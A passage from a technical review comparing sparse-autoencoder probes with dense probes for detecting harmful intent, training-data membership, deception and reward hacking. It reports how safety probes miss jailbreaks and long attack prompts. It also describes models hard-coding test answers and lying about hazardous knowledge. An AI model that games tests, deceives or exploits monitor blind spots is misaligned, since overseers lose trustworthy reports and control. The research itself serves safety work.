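| AUROC of the dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Shortfall on the reconstruction, original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
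| Shortfall on the reconstruction, SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The post's summary calls the reconstruction probes "significantly worse" on OOD prompts, while its later discussion calls them "slightly worse" in general. "Slightly" is accurate for familiar prompts, but the shortfall on OOD prompts with the original SAE is about 27 times as large, which supports the stronger wording. An AUROC of 0.999 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with about 1 in 20 at 0.951.

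The difference is also too large to be due to chance in sampling the prompts. If half of the 3,850 prompts were harmful and all were independent, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.95 would be about 0.004. The true uncertainty is larger because many prompts share the same jailbreak and because another SAE might have done better or worse.

A monitor that must raise few false alarms could miss more harmful prompts than the AUROC suggests. Llorente-Saguer measured what share of harmful prompts a classifier catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.994, caught 93%, while ShieldGemma, with an AUROC of 0.939, caught 30%. Two classifiers with the same AUROC can differ on this measure, so we can't work out what share the reconstruction probe would have caught from its AUROC alone.

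The shortfall has two possible explanations. The SAE may reconstruct unfamiliar prompts badly and leave the information about harmful intent in the error. Or the reconstruction may keep that information but weaken it, so that the probe learned to rely on other cues during training. Suppose that harmful intent and an aggressive tone occur together in the training prompts but not in the OOD prompts. If the SAE shrinks the intent direction but preserves the tone direction, a probe trained on reconstructions will give more weight to tone and fail on the OOD prompts, even though intent can still be decoded from their reconstructions.

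Training a new probe on reconstructions of some of the OOD prompts would help separate these explanations. If it reached 0.999 on the remaining prompts' reconstructions, the information must have survived. Calculating w·e for the OOD prompts, where w is the dense probe's weights, would also show how much of the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless prompts comes from the error. The published differences come from probes trained separately on x and x̂, so they are indirect evidence about what e contains.

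In either case the loss is partial, since an AUROC of about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts is still far above chance.

### Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data

After poor first results, Smith and colleagues wondered whether they had used the wrong SAEs. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations on ordinary web-style text, formatted as if a user had typed it. The training data included none of the chat model's own replies, so the SAEs might lack latents for concepts that matter mainly in conversations.

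The researchers tried two approaches: training new SAEs only on chat data, and fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both helped about equally, so they used fine-tuning, which takes less compute. It considerably improved the best single latents, and in some cases one latent performed almost as well as the dense probe. The k-sparse probes also improved, especially with low-L0 SAEs. Overall, they report, fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

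The reconstruction probe's OOD shortfall fell by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, so the figure of one half presumably describes the sparse probes. This suggests that fine-tuning did more to concentrate information about harmful intent in a few latents than to recover information the SAE had lost. The evidence is weak, though, because the two shortfalls differ by only 0.009 and the researchers describe their setup as possibly very noisy.

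Other changes to the training made no clear difference. One variation reset some of the latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing latents were too settled to learn chat concepts. Another added the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data, sometimes repeating them. If the problem were that the SAEs had seen too few harmful requests, the extra prompts should have helped.

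### Why a gap might remain

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a probe can learn from its training examples, namely chance patterns in the sample, cues that hold only for that kind of prompt, and the true sign of harmful intent. The dense and k-sparse probes were both almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, so neither had learned many chance patterns. The k-sparse probes must have relied more than the dense probes on cues that failed on the out-of-distribution prompts.

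One possible reason is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. The label might also be fuzzy and depend on the values of whoever wrote the datasets, but then it would be odd for a dense probe to generalise so well.

The problem could instead be the dictionary. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely, or it may lack some of the directions, so the probe has to approximate them with the available latents. The researchers also point out that a dictionary may represent misleading cues as well as it represents the true sign, in which case nothing would make a sparse probe favor the true sign. They guess that several of these causes contribute.

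The reconstruction probe can use any number of latents, so the complexity of harmful intent can't account for its shortfall. Misleading cues alone can't account for it either, because the dense probe had access to the same cues. The dictionary must have removed or weakened the true sign of harmful intent.

Other results make a faulty dictionary plausible. SAEs can explain most of the variance in artificial data and still miss most of its known concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, adds that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error term. Neither finding is about harmful intent, so they show only that it would be unsurprising for an SAE to miss it.

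The dense probe's success also doesn't prove that the model has one direction for harmful intent that a good SAE should find. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in two ways on the same layer of four chat models, using either the highest values over the prompt's tokens or the activation at its last token. Both detected harmful prompts well, but the directions were about 73° apart. A probe finds a direction that separates the examples under one way of summarizing their activations, and the model may compute harm differently.

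### Does sparse probing test the SAE?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said in a discussion of the results that researchers had initially hoped SAEs would provide a complete decomposition into crisp concepts, as well as discover unexpected things in a model. He thought such a decomposition should have done better on this task.

Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probes don't test whether an SAE has split every activation perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing. Even if one had, he wouldn't necessarily expect sparse probes to generalise much better than dense ones. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks thought this might have been true but considered the arguments for it weak, and he saw the negative result as reflecting a limit of interpretability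 in general.

Marks would be right if, for example, a perfect dictionary had separate latents for weapons, fraud, poisons and a hundred other harmful subjects. A probe with five latents would miss most harmful requests, while a dense probe could give some weight to every subject, so the sparse probe would do worse even though the dictionary was complete.

The objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction probe. With a perfect dictionary, x̂ would equal x and the two probes would perform identically. The OOD shortfall is therefore evidence about the SAE itself, and Marks agrees that poor reconstruction should count against SAEs specifically.

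Nanda replied that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. An SAE probe that came close to the dense probe's performance would have been good enough. Nanda took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

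Nanda also said that the probing result was only one reason for becoming more pessimistic about SAEs, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. The other reasons were that other attempts to use SAEs had failed, their known defects had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or consisted of discovering things.

Smith and colleagues concede part of Marks's point in the post itself, writing that in hindsight they are much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe on OOD data. Another reply to Marks compared SAEs to clustering, which can give a useful first picture of some data but often draws boundaries in awkward places. It added that a method trained with labels will probably work better once a researcher has a hypothesis. Marks largely agreed, and accepted that people who had hoped SAEs would list every feature of a model had more reason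 to change their minds.

Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person uses the meanings of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had earlier applied this to a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. They removed the latents related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks notes that simply deleting gendered words from the text also works well, which makes the success less impressive. Still, the test uses the one advantage that latents have over a dense probe's weights, which is that people can interpret them. The DeepMind team used that advantage only to clean its data.

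Another objection, from a reader of the post, was that the SAE might have learned the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the datasets. A dense probe trained on the datasets' labels would then outperform the latent even if the latent described the model better. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse. A difference between the two concepts could explain why single latents fail, but not why a probe that can combine all the latents also falls short.

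### Later work on SAEs and probes

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and their team deprioritized fundamental research on them. They said the probing results alone wouldn't have justified this decision. It also drew on negative findings elsewhere about probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, including work at Apollo Research in which dense probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The team kept SAEs as a tool, and recommended that other researchers study why SAEs fail at practical tasks rather than concentrate on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

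The Google DeepMind team held to this view in its December 2025 essay, writing that the prediction that sparse probes would generalise better seems to have been largely false. The team mentions one counterexample, in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though they did worse when the data were only in English. It recommends SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for, and labelled data for studying a known concept. Smith and Nanda also supervised a project that uses SAEs to analyse text datasets, for example by finding differences between them.

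In the same month, the team released a new suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, but Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirmed that fundamental SAE research remained a low priority. The chat models' SAEs follow the training method from the harmful-intent study. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took SAEs trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on the chat models' replies to real users' prompts. They list as an open problem how to measure what SAEs miss and how much it matters in practice.

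In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They also found that a simple linear probe can generalise much worse than in the 2025 study. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attack requests, 70% of the same requests with known jailbreaks, and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts.

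The two studies differ in ways that probably matter. Smith and colleagues included some jailbreaks in their training data and tested on others, while Kramár and colleagues included none. Averaging also dilutes a short request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Kramár and colleagues counted mistakes at a threshold fixed in advance instead of measuring AUROC.

Taking the maximum of a running average of the scores cut the misses on long prompts to under 2%, but the probe then wrongly flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. A probe that was trained on long prompts and learned which tokens to attend to missed 1.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. The activations contained the information that the averaging probe had missed, so a failed linear probe on the full activation can be as misleading as a failed probe on the latents.

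## Traces of fine-tuning data in the error term

The harmful-intent experiment gave only indirect evidence about the error, because it compared probes on the activation and the reconstruction. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a study listed for ICML 2026, trains detectors on the error term itself to identify whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The detectors perform better on the error than on the reconstruction.

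### Membership inference

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a model's training data included a given document. An attacker computes a score for the document and answers "member" if the score passes a threshold. The simplest scores described in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) use the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the document's tokens. Models usually predict text better after training on it, so a low loss suggests membership.

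But some documents are easy for any model to predict, so a common correction subtracts the loss of a second model, called the reference model, from the target model's loss. If the target model has a loss of 2 on a document, a reference loss of 3 means the text is unusually easy for the target, while a reference loss of 2 means the text is probably just simple.

Membership inference attacks on pretraining data often do little better than guessing, because the corpora are huge and a model sees most documents only a few times. Fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset can leave stronger traces. It also makes the attacks easier to test, because whoever fine-tunes the model knows exactly which documents were in the dataset.

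The signal seems to depend partly on exact wording. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) used an SAE to guide paraphrases that changed the wording of training texts but kept their meaning. Leading attacks performed worse when models were fine-tuned on the paraphrases. If latents mostly represent concepts that many texts share, a dictionary might leave out the trace of one text's wording.

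### Detectors on the two parts of the activation

*The Dark Subspace* splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, then trains a membership detector on each. The first experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models whose pretraining text is public. Membership was harder to detect from the reconstruction, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. They also outperformed detectors trained on the reconstruction across ten combinations of model and SAE, covering six architecture families.

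The published abstract gives no AUROC figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. AUROCs of 0.90 on the error and 0.60 on the reconstruction would fit the description, as would 0.62 and 0.60. The consistency is still informative, because if neither part were better and the settings were independent, the error would have the higher AUROC in all ten about once in 1,024 times. That chance would be higher if some settings shared documents or training methods.

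The result supports the claim that the error contains information about membership. It only partly supports the claim that the reconstruction lacks this information, because the abstract describes detection from the reconstruction as weaker, not impossible.

One reason for the loss might be that the SAE was trained on the original model, before fine-tuning, so its dictionary could not include directions that appeared later. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth, 2026) isolates the vector that a fine-tuning adapter adds to the residual stream. Such a vector need not align with the directions the SAE learned.

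But the latents of an SAE trained on the original model can still reflect fine-tuning. Chopra (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* that these latents differed significantly before and after fine-tuning, even though the model's activations had very high cosine similarity. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues likewise argue in *Feature Drift* that the original model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning. An SAE's latents could therefore show that a model has been fine-tuned but miss the much finer detail of which documents it was fine-tuned on.

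### What the controls exclude

A detector can separate documents that were in the training data from those that weren't by picking up some other difference between the two groups. Some attacks on language models appeared to detect membership only because the two groups came from different periods. *The Dark Subspace* checks for differences in activation norms, document length and the words used, regardless of order (a "bag of words"), and finds that none of them accounts for the pattern.

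The word counts are the most important of these checks. If the fine-tuning documents contained many rare names and the SAE reconstructed them badly, the error would separate members from non-members better than the reconstruction would, even in a model trained on neither group.

The fourth control retrains the detector on shuffled labels. If the detector still did well, it would be exploiting a flaw in the experiment, such as overlap between its training and test examples. Shuffling can't rule out real differences between the two groups of texts, because it breaks the link between the labels and those differences as well as the link between the labels and membership.

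In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) measure how much such differences can contribute. Their probes separate passages that a model memorised in pretraining, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from paraphrases that it can't recite. They test each probe on a passage left out of the probe's training. As a baseline, they train the same kind of probe to separate two sets of unmemorised paraphrases.

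With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 50%. Yet the baseline probe reached roughly 70% in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in those of Mistral-7B, although there was no memorisation to detect. A membership detector could therefore pass the shuffling test even if much of its accuracy came from differences between the texts, including differences in word order that a bag of words misses.

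A stronger control would be to fine-tune two copies of a model on different halves of the same collection and run every document through both. Each document would be in the fine-tuning data of only one copy, so the text alone could not reveal membership.

### Could shrinkage explain the result?

The abstract doesn't mention shrinkage, but uniform shrinkage alone can't explain why membership is easier to detect from the error than from the reconstruction. If every reconstruction were the activation shrunk by a constant factor, membership could be detected from the error, but only as well as from the reconstruction.

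Uneven shrinkage can leave traces of fine-tuning data in a sparse autoencoder's error term. If training on a document strengthens a concept but leaves it below its latent's threshold, the whole increase ends up in the error, even though the dictionary contains a direction for that concept.

Refitting the strengths of the active latents by least squares would test part of this explanation. The new error would be perpendicular to every active latent's direction, so it would contain nothing those latents could have captured by being stronger. Inactive latents would need a separate test with lower thresholds. If the error still outperformed the reconstruction after both changes, a gap in the dictionary would be much more likely.

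Alternatively, any compression might have the same effect. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which activations vary most and discards the rest. A faint trace of one document is unlikely to lie along those directions, so PCA might lose it too.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) made this comparison for a different property, whether an image classifier is about to give a wrong answer. Its detector compares the error on a new image with the errors on similar images of the same class. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.7264 with the error from an SAE that has 6,144 latents, 32 of them active at a time. It reached 0.7662 with the part of the activation that PCA discards, even though the SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better than PCA did.

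The paper attributes the difference to geometry. PCA discards the same directions for every image, which makes its errors easy to compare, while an SAE's errors don't lie in a fixed subspace because it chooses different latents for each image. This handicap matters most for a detector that relies on distances between examples, so it may not carry over to linear probes. Still, the comparison shows that useful information in an SAE's error needn't be related to sparsity, and without a PCA baseline, the membership result could reflect compression in general.

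### Truth, reward hacking and defects

Few other experiments have measured how much a detector relies on the error. The closest is a side experiment by Tiwari and colleagues with a probe for reward hacking, where a model games its training signal. The probe separates correct programs from programs with hard-coded answers, which pass the tests the model can see but fail the hidden ones. Tiwari and colleagues split the existing probe's score into a reconstruction term, w·x̂, and an error term, w·e, rather than training a new probe on the error. The reconstruction accounted for 26% of the probe's margin and the error for 74%.

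If w·e were 7.4 for every program, it would make up most of a margin of 10 but would not help distinguish hard-coded programs from correct ones. The researchers also removed the latents that mattered most to the probe, which flipped 32.7% of predictions from the reconstruction but only 2.1% of predictions from the full activation. Something outside those latents evidently kept the predictions stable. The error is the obvious candidate, although a large constant would also have this effect.

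The results for their truth probe look different. Removing the probe's whole direction from Gemma's activations changed 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers, and removing the 16 latents that mattered to both the probe and the answer had two-thirds of that effect. If the effects were additive, the error and the other 16,368 latents would together account for only the remaining third. They may not be additive, because removing a latent also removes content that lies off the probe's direction. Still, the two cases suggest that the share of a probe's evidence left in the error depends heavily on the property being probed.

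A detector for defects in images falls in between. De Santis and colleagues usually keep the error when they edit latents. When they dropped it without editing any latents, the average AUROC across 40 image categories fell from 0.8724 to 0.8368. As with harmful intent, most but not all of the useful information survived the reconstruction.

### A readable trace that the model may not need

A detector on the error shows that a trace is readable there, not that the model uses it. Rupa and Andy tested this distinction for memorised text in Pythia-70M, without an SAE. They took the direction w that their probe read at layer 4 of 6, scaled it to length 1 and removed it from the activation h:

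h′ = h − (h·w)w

The measure of the trace is the probe's accuracy on memorised passages minus the accuracy of the paraphrase baseline. This gap fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at layer 4. The model still recited the passages, but its average log-probability per token fell by between 0.053 and 0.116, so the typical probability of each correct token fell by 5% to 11%.

The drop in the gap makes the original trace look clearer than it was. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a gap of 0.643 means the baseline probe's accuracy was 0.357 or lower, which is worse than guessing. At least 0.143 of the gap therefore comes from the baseline probe scoring below chance, probably because there were only seven passages. A test with 30 passages gave firmer evidence of the trace, with a probe accuracy of 0.965, but the removal experiment used the seven-passage set.

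The later layers also partly rebuilt the trace by layer 6, and the average gap over all six layers fell only from 0.323 to 0.193. The model may have recited the text from copies of the information that the intervention missed. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't need this direction at layer 4 to recite the text, but not that memorisation and recitation use separate parts of the activation.

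Another of their results suggests that the probe's direction and recitation are related. They trained the model to remove the difference between memorised and control passages along that direction at every layer. Recall then fell by 3.25 nats per token, which cut the typical probability of each correct token to about 4% of its former value. Training can change much more than the direction it targets, so this doesn't prove that the direction causes recitation.

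*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) has a simpler example of a readable direction that did not cause a behaviour. At one stage of training, a language model with 160 million parameters does worse than chance at choosing the right name. The model's activations contain a direction that marks whether a name has appeared before, which made it a plausible cause of the errors. Subtracting the direction lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230. If the direction had been causing the errors, subtracting it should have raised accuracy.

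*The Dark Subspace* is only partly comparable, because its probe detects text that a model can reproduce, whereas a membership detector should also flag training documents that the model can't reproduce. In the 30-passage test, Rupa and Andy took both the memorised passages and the controls from Pythia's training data. The model could reproduce 98% of the tokens in the memorised passages and 35% of those in the controls.

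### Removing knowledge by editing latents

Methods that suppress a behaviour through an SAE typically lower or delete a few latents. *CANARY* (2026), for instance, reports cutting harmful outputs from 70% to 10% in this way. If the edit changes the reconstruction from x̂ to x̂′ and keeps the error, the new activation is

x′ = x̂′ + e

After the edit, a linear detector with weights w computes w·x̂′ + w·e. Deleting any number of latents leaves w·e unchanged, so any membership evidence in e is still in the activation at that layer.

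Discarding the error as well would remove this evidence, but it would also damage the model's predictions and leave the weaker trace in the reconstruction. Editing one layer may not be enough either, since Pythia's later layers partly rebuilt the trace that Rupa and Andy had removed.

How much a trace matters depends on the purpose of the edit. If the purpose is privacy, a readable trace is a leak even if the model doesn't use it. Anyone who can inspect the activations, such as a user of an open model, can tell from the trace that a document was in the training data, though not what the document says. For someone who sees only the model's text, the trace matters only if it changes that text.

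To suppress a dangerous behaviour, we need to know whether the model can still produce it from what remains, and membership detectors can't determine this. Rupa and Andy cite work in which ordinary further training brought back content that unlearning (deliberately removing knowledge from a model) had appeared to remove. Something usable must have survived in those models, though nobody has located it in an SAE's error.

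Other ways of removing knowledge also leave traces that a probe can read. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, lowered Pythia-70M's recall by 62 nats per token and ruined its general ability. A new probe at the last layer still scored 0.929, the same as before. This is a coarse measure, since the probe classified 13 of 14 texts correctly (seven passages and seven controls). In a tiny transformer that had memorised one secret, five published unlearning methods all left the probe at 100%, though four of them stopped the model from reciting the secret.

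Checking an edit should include training a new probe afterwards and looking at its errors as well as its accuracy. After an edit with Rupa and Andy's own training method, a new probe at Pythia's last layer got every held-out passage wrong. Reversing its answers made them all correct, so the information was still there even though 0% accuracy looked like complete erasure.

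## Sparse latents against dense probes across many tasks

A result about one property, such as harmful intent or membership, might not hold for others. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE latents with probes on the full activation across 113 classification tasks. The latents gave no consistent advantage, whether the training data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different in kind from the test data. They did not probe the reconstruction or the error term, so the performance gaps they found could have causes other than information left in the error.

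### The tasks and the probes

Every task is a yes-or-no question about a text of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Some questions are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The probes take the activation at the text's last token as input, from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where dense probes performed best.

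The researchers trained five baseline methods on the full activation. One was logistic regression, the usual way to train a dense linear probe. Another was a similar regression that first used PCA to reduce the activation to 100 dimensions or fewer. The other three were nonlinear: k-nearest neighbors (which labels a text by its most similar training texts), XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network. Logistic regression had the highest test score most often.

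The SAE probes were k-sparse probes on Gemma Scope latents. The researchers kept the k latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They used k = 16 and k = 128 with SAEs of three widths, from about 16,000 to a million latents. Early trials showed that width hardly mattered but a higher L0 helped, so they took the SAE with the highest L0 at each width.

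Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. They recorded the chosen method's AUROC on separate test data, once with only the baselines to choose from and once with the SAE probes as well. The difference measures what SAE probes add to the baselines. Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would overstate their performance, because one of them would probably do well by luck.

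That difference can be negative. If the best baseline scores 0.90 on both sets, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data, adding the SAE probe lowers the test score by 0.02. This can happen with any of the six SAE probes, so the procedure may be slightly unfair to SAEs. But SAE probes also did worse on average when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the baseline on test data.

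### Results in five conditions

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

This did not surprise the researchers, because a dense probe with plenty of good data needs little help. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to help more when the data are poor, and tested this in four ways:

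| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | An SAE probe did worse on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | The kind of text in the test set, on eight tasks | An SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression |

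The experiments on label noise and shifted data compared two probes directly, because validation data that is mislabeled or drawn from a different distribution than the test data can't show which method will do best on the test.

The practitioner would have chosen SAE probes on as many as 40 tasks in some of these conditions, but this is poor evidence that the SAE probes were better. With only a handful of training examples, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe.

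They repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, except the one on shifted data, and reached the same conclusion, although a few tasks favoured SAEs more clearly than any had with Gemma. They also tried eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Vague or mistaken labels might explain a gap between SAE latents and dense probes on real text. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids that problem by building artificial activations from known features, so every label is correct. It measures performance with F1, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974, averaged over the 4,096 most frequent features,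 with an AUROC of 0.9999. A linear classifier could therefore detect these features almost perfectly from the activations, while the SAE's latents matched them less well.

### A latent that responds only to English

Of the eight shifted tests, three translated the texts into another language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard language tests.

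Kantamneni and colleagues examined three of the tasks on which SAE probes did badly, to test whether the probes had relied on latents that matched the training labels by accident. For each task, they took the eight best latents, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. Using only the most relevant latent instead of all eight raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on the third. Even where it helped, the gain was much smaller than the loss caused by the shift.

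The latents themselves were a more likely cause. On the "living room" task, one latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. The latent did respond to mentions of living rooms and parlours, as described. But when the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, it responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

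This failure need not involve the error term. Let m and g be perpendicular unit vectors, where m represents living rooms in any language and g represents English. The English phrase gives the activation x = m + g, and the French phrase gives x = m. A latent that computes (m + g)·x − 1.5 and sets negative results to zero has the value 0.5 for the English phrase and 0 for the French one.

If no other latent represents m in the French text, m ends up in the error. But the dictionary may have a separate latent for the French phrase, with a direction along m. The error could then be zero, yet a probe trained on latents from English text would still fail on the French text. The French latent was zero in every training example, so the probe could not learn a weight for it.

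A probe on the reconstruction would succeed in this second case. If trained on English, it would learn to detect m, which would still be present in French even though a different latent supplied it. The drop in probe performance that the DeepMind team found on reconstructions of unfamiliar prompts is therefore better evidence than the living-room result that an SAE omits information.

The score of 0.64 is hard to interpret. A latent that stayed at zero on every French text would score 0.5, so this one must have responded to something else in them. The best of the eight latents in French, at 0.648, was described as representing laboratory equipment. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that its description was wrong or that the French texts contained some accidental cue.

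### Causes of a gap

When latents do worse than a dense probe, there are at least four possible explanations, and only one of them is about the error term:

| Cause | Where the information is | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE drops the information | In the error term | A probe on the reconstruction does badly even when trained on the same kind of text |
| The probe may use too few latents | In latents that it wasn't allowed to use | The score rises as k grows |
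| The dictionary splits the concept into narrow latents | In different latents for different kinds of text | The probe fails on new texts, but a probe retrained on them succeeds |
| The concept is spread over many latents at once | In many latents, each slightly informative | Single latents do badly even on familiar texts, but a probe on all of them does well |

Several causes can affect the same task. For instance, limiting k does the most harm when the concept is split or spread.

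When Kantamneni and colleagues raised k from 1 to 512 for one SAE, AUROC rose on almost all of the 113 tasks. The SAE and its error did not change, so the improvement came entirely from information already in the latents.

They also published results that hint that some task-relevant information is lost to the error. With k fixed at 128, probes on an SAE with an L0 of 408 usually did better than probes on one with an L0 of 68. For recognising headlines about Iran, the AUROC was 0.947 with the higher L0, 0.892 with the lower one and 0.991 with the dense probe. For deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, the scores were 0.823, 0.785 and 0.891. An SAE with more active latents normally leaves less in the error, which would explain the improvement. But the two SAEs also have different dictionaries, and the one with the higher L0 may have had more suitable latents.

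Absorption is a less obvious form of splitting. A dictionary might have one latent for animals and another for lions. Because the lion latent's direction can include the "animal" part, the SAE can represent lions with one fewer active latent by leaving the animal latent at zero. A probe that relied on the animal latent would then miss every lion. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that for these reasons an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

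The usual way of choosing latents may miss suitable ones even when the dictionary contains them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question has an answer. They chose latents using 2,000 questions about short passages, then tested them on four other datasets, including equations with missing variables and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities.

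On the original kind of question, the best latents were about 80% accurate and a dense probe about 90%. On the other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely, and neither method was reliably better. A few latents did well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly.

The researchers then searched for latents directly on the other datasets. At layer 20 they found good ones for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but these were not the latents they had picked using the original questions. The SAE's latents therefore contained information about answerability for those datasets that the researchers had missed in their original search. Combining more of the original latents improved performance on familiar questions but did not beat the best single latent on new ones.

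*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a network trained on neutrino detection data. A linear probe on the full activation predicted errors in direction estimates with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for this property. The information may be spread over many latents, or it may be in the sparse autoencoder's error term.

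Another cause is the SAE's encoder, which may choose the wrong latents for an unfamiliar combination of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three concepts. Even an SAE trained with the correct latent values failed to reconstruct a new pair of concepts. Sparse coding, which searches for the best latents separately for each activation, recovered the pair. According to the paper, linear probes can also fail on new combinations when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so a dense probe is not always a reliable baseline.

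### Detecting deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares SAE probes with dense probes for detecting deception. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) cites the result as evidence that SAE probes generalise less well than dense ones to unfamiliar data.

A later comparison found a smaller difference. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B with 1,000 examples from a dataset that contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. As an upper bound, they also trained a probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. The upper-bound probes read the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?",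 to which the researchers had already filled in the answer "No". The AUROCs were:

| Kind of lie | Dense | Latents | Upper bound, dense | Upper bound, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
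| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The two ordinary probes performed about equally, but three of the four rows are near or below chance. An AUROC of 0.35 means the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The probes' similar scores are weak evidence about what the SAE preserves when neither probe has learned to recognise the lies in the test.

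The upper bounds are more informative. A probe trained on the right kind of lie did nearly as well on the latents as on the full activation, so the SAE kept most of the relevant information about these lies. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so small differences in either comparison could be due to chance.

### Pooling over tokens

Some of the disagreement about SAE probes comes from which tokens the probes use. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments. If a threat appears early in a long conversation, the activation at the last token may contain little information about it. Pooling combines information from every token before the probe classifies the conversation.

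A simple way to pool is to take each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. If a latent represents threats, its maximum shows whether the text contains one. This makes much less sense for the coordinates of an activation, because a concept is usually a direction that involves many coordinates. Taking each coordinate's maximum separately can combine numbers from unrelated tokens into a vector that matches no token's activation.

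Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), had reported that max-pooled latents did as well as or slightly better than raw activations on artificial prompts about biological weapons. But their pooled dense probe took the maximum of each coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly and built a stronger dense baseline, an attention probe:

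score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

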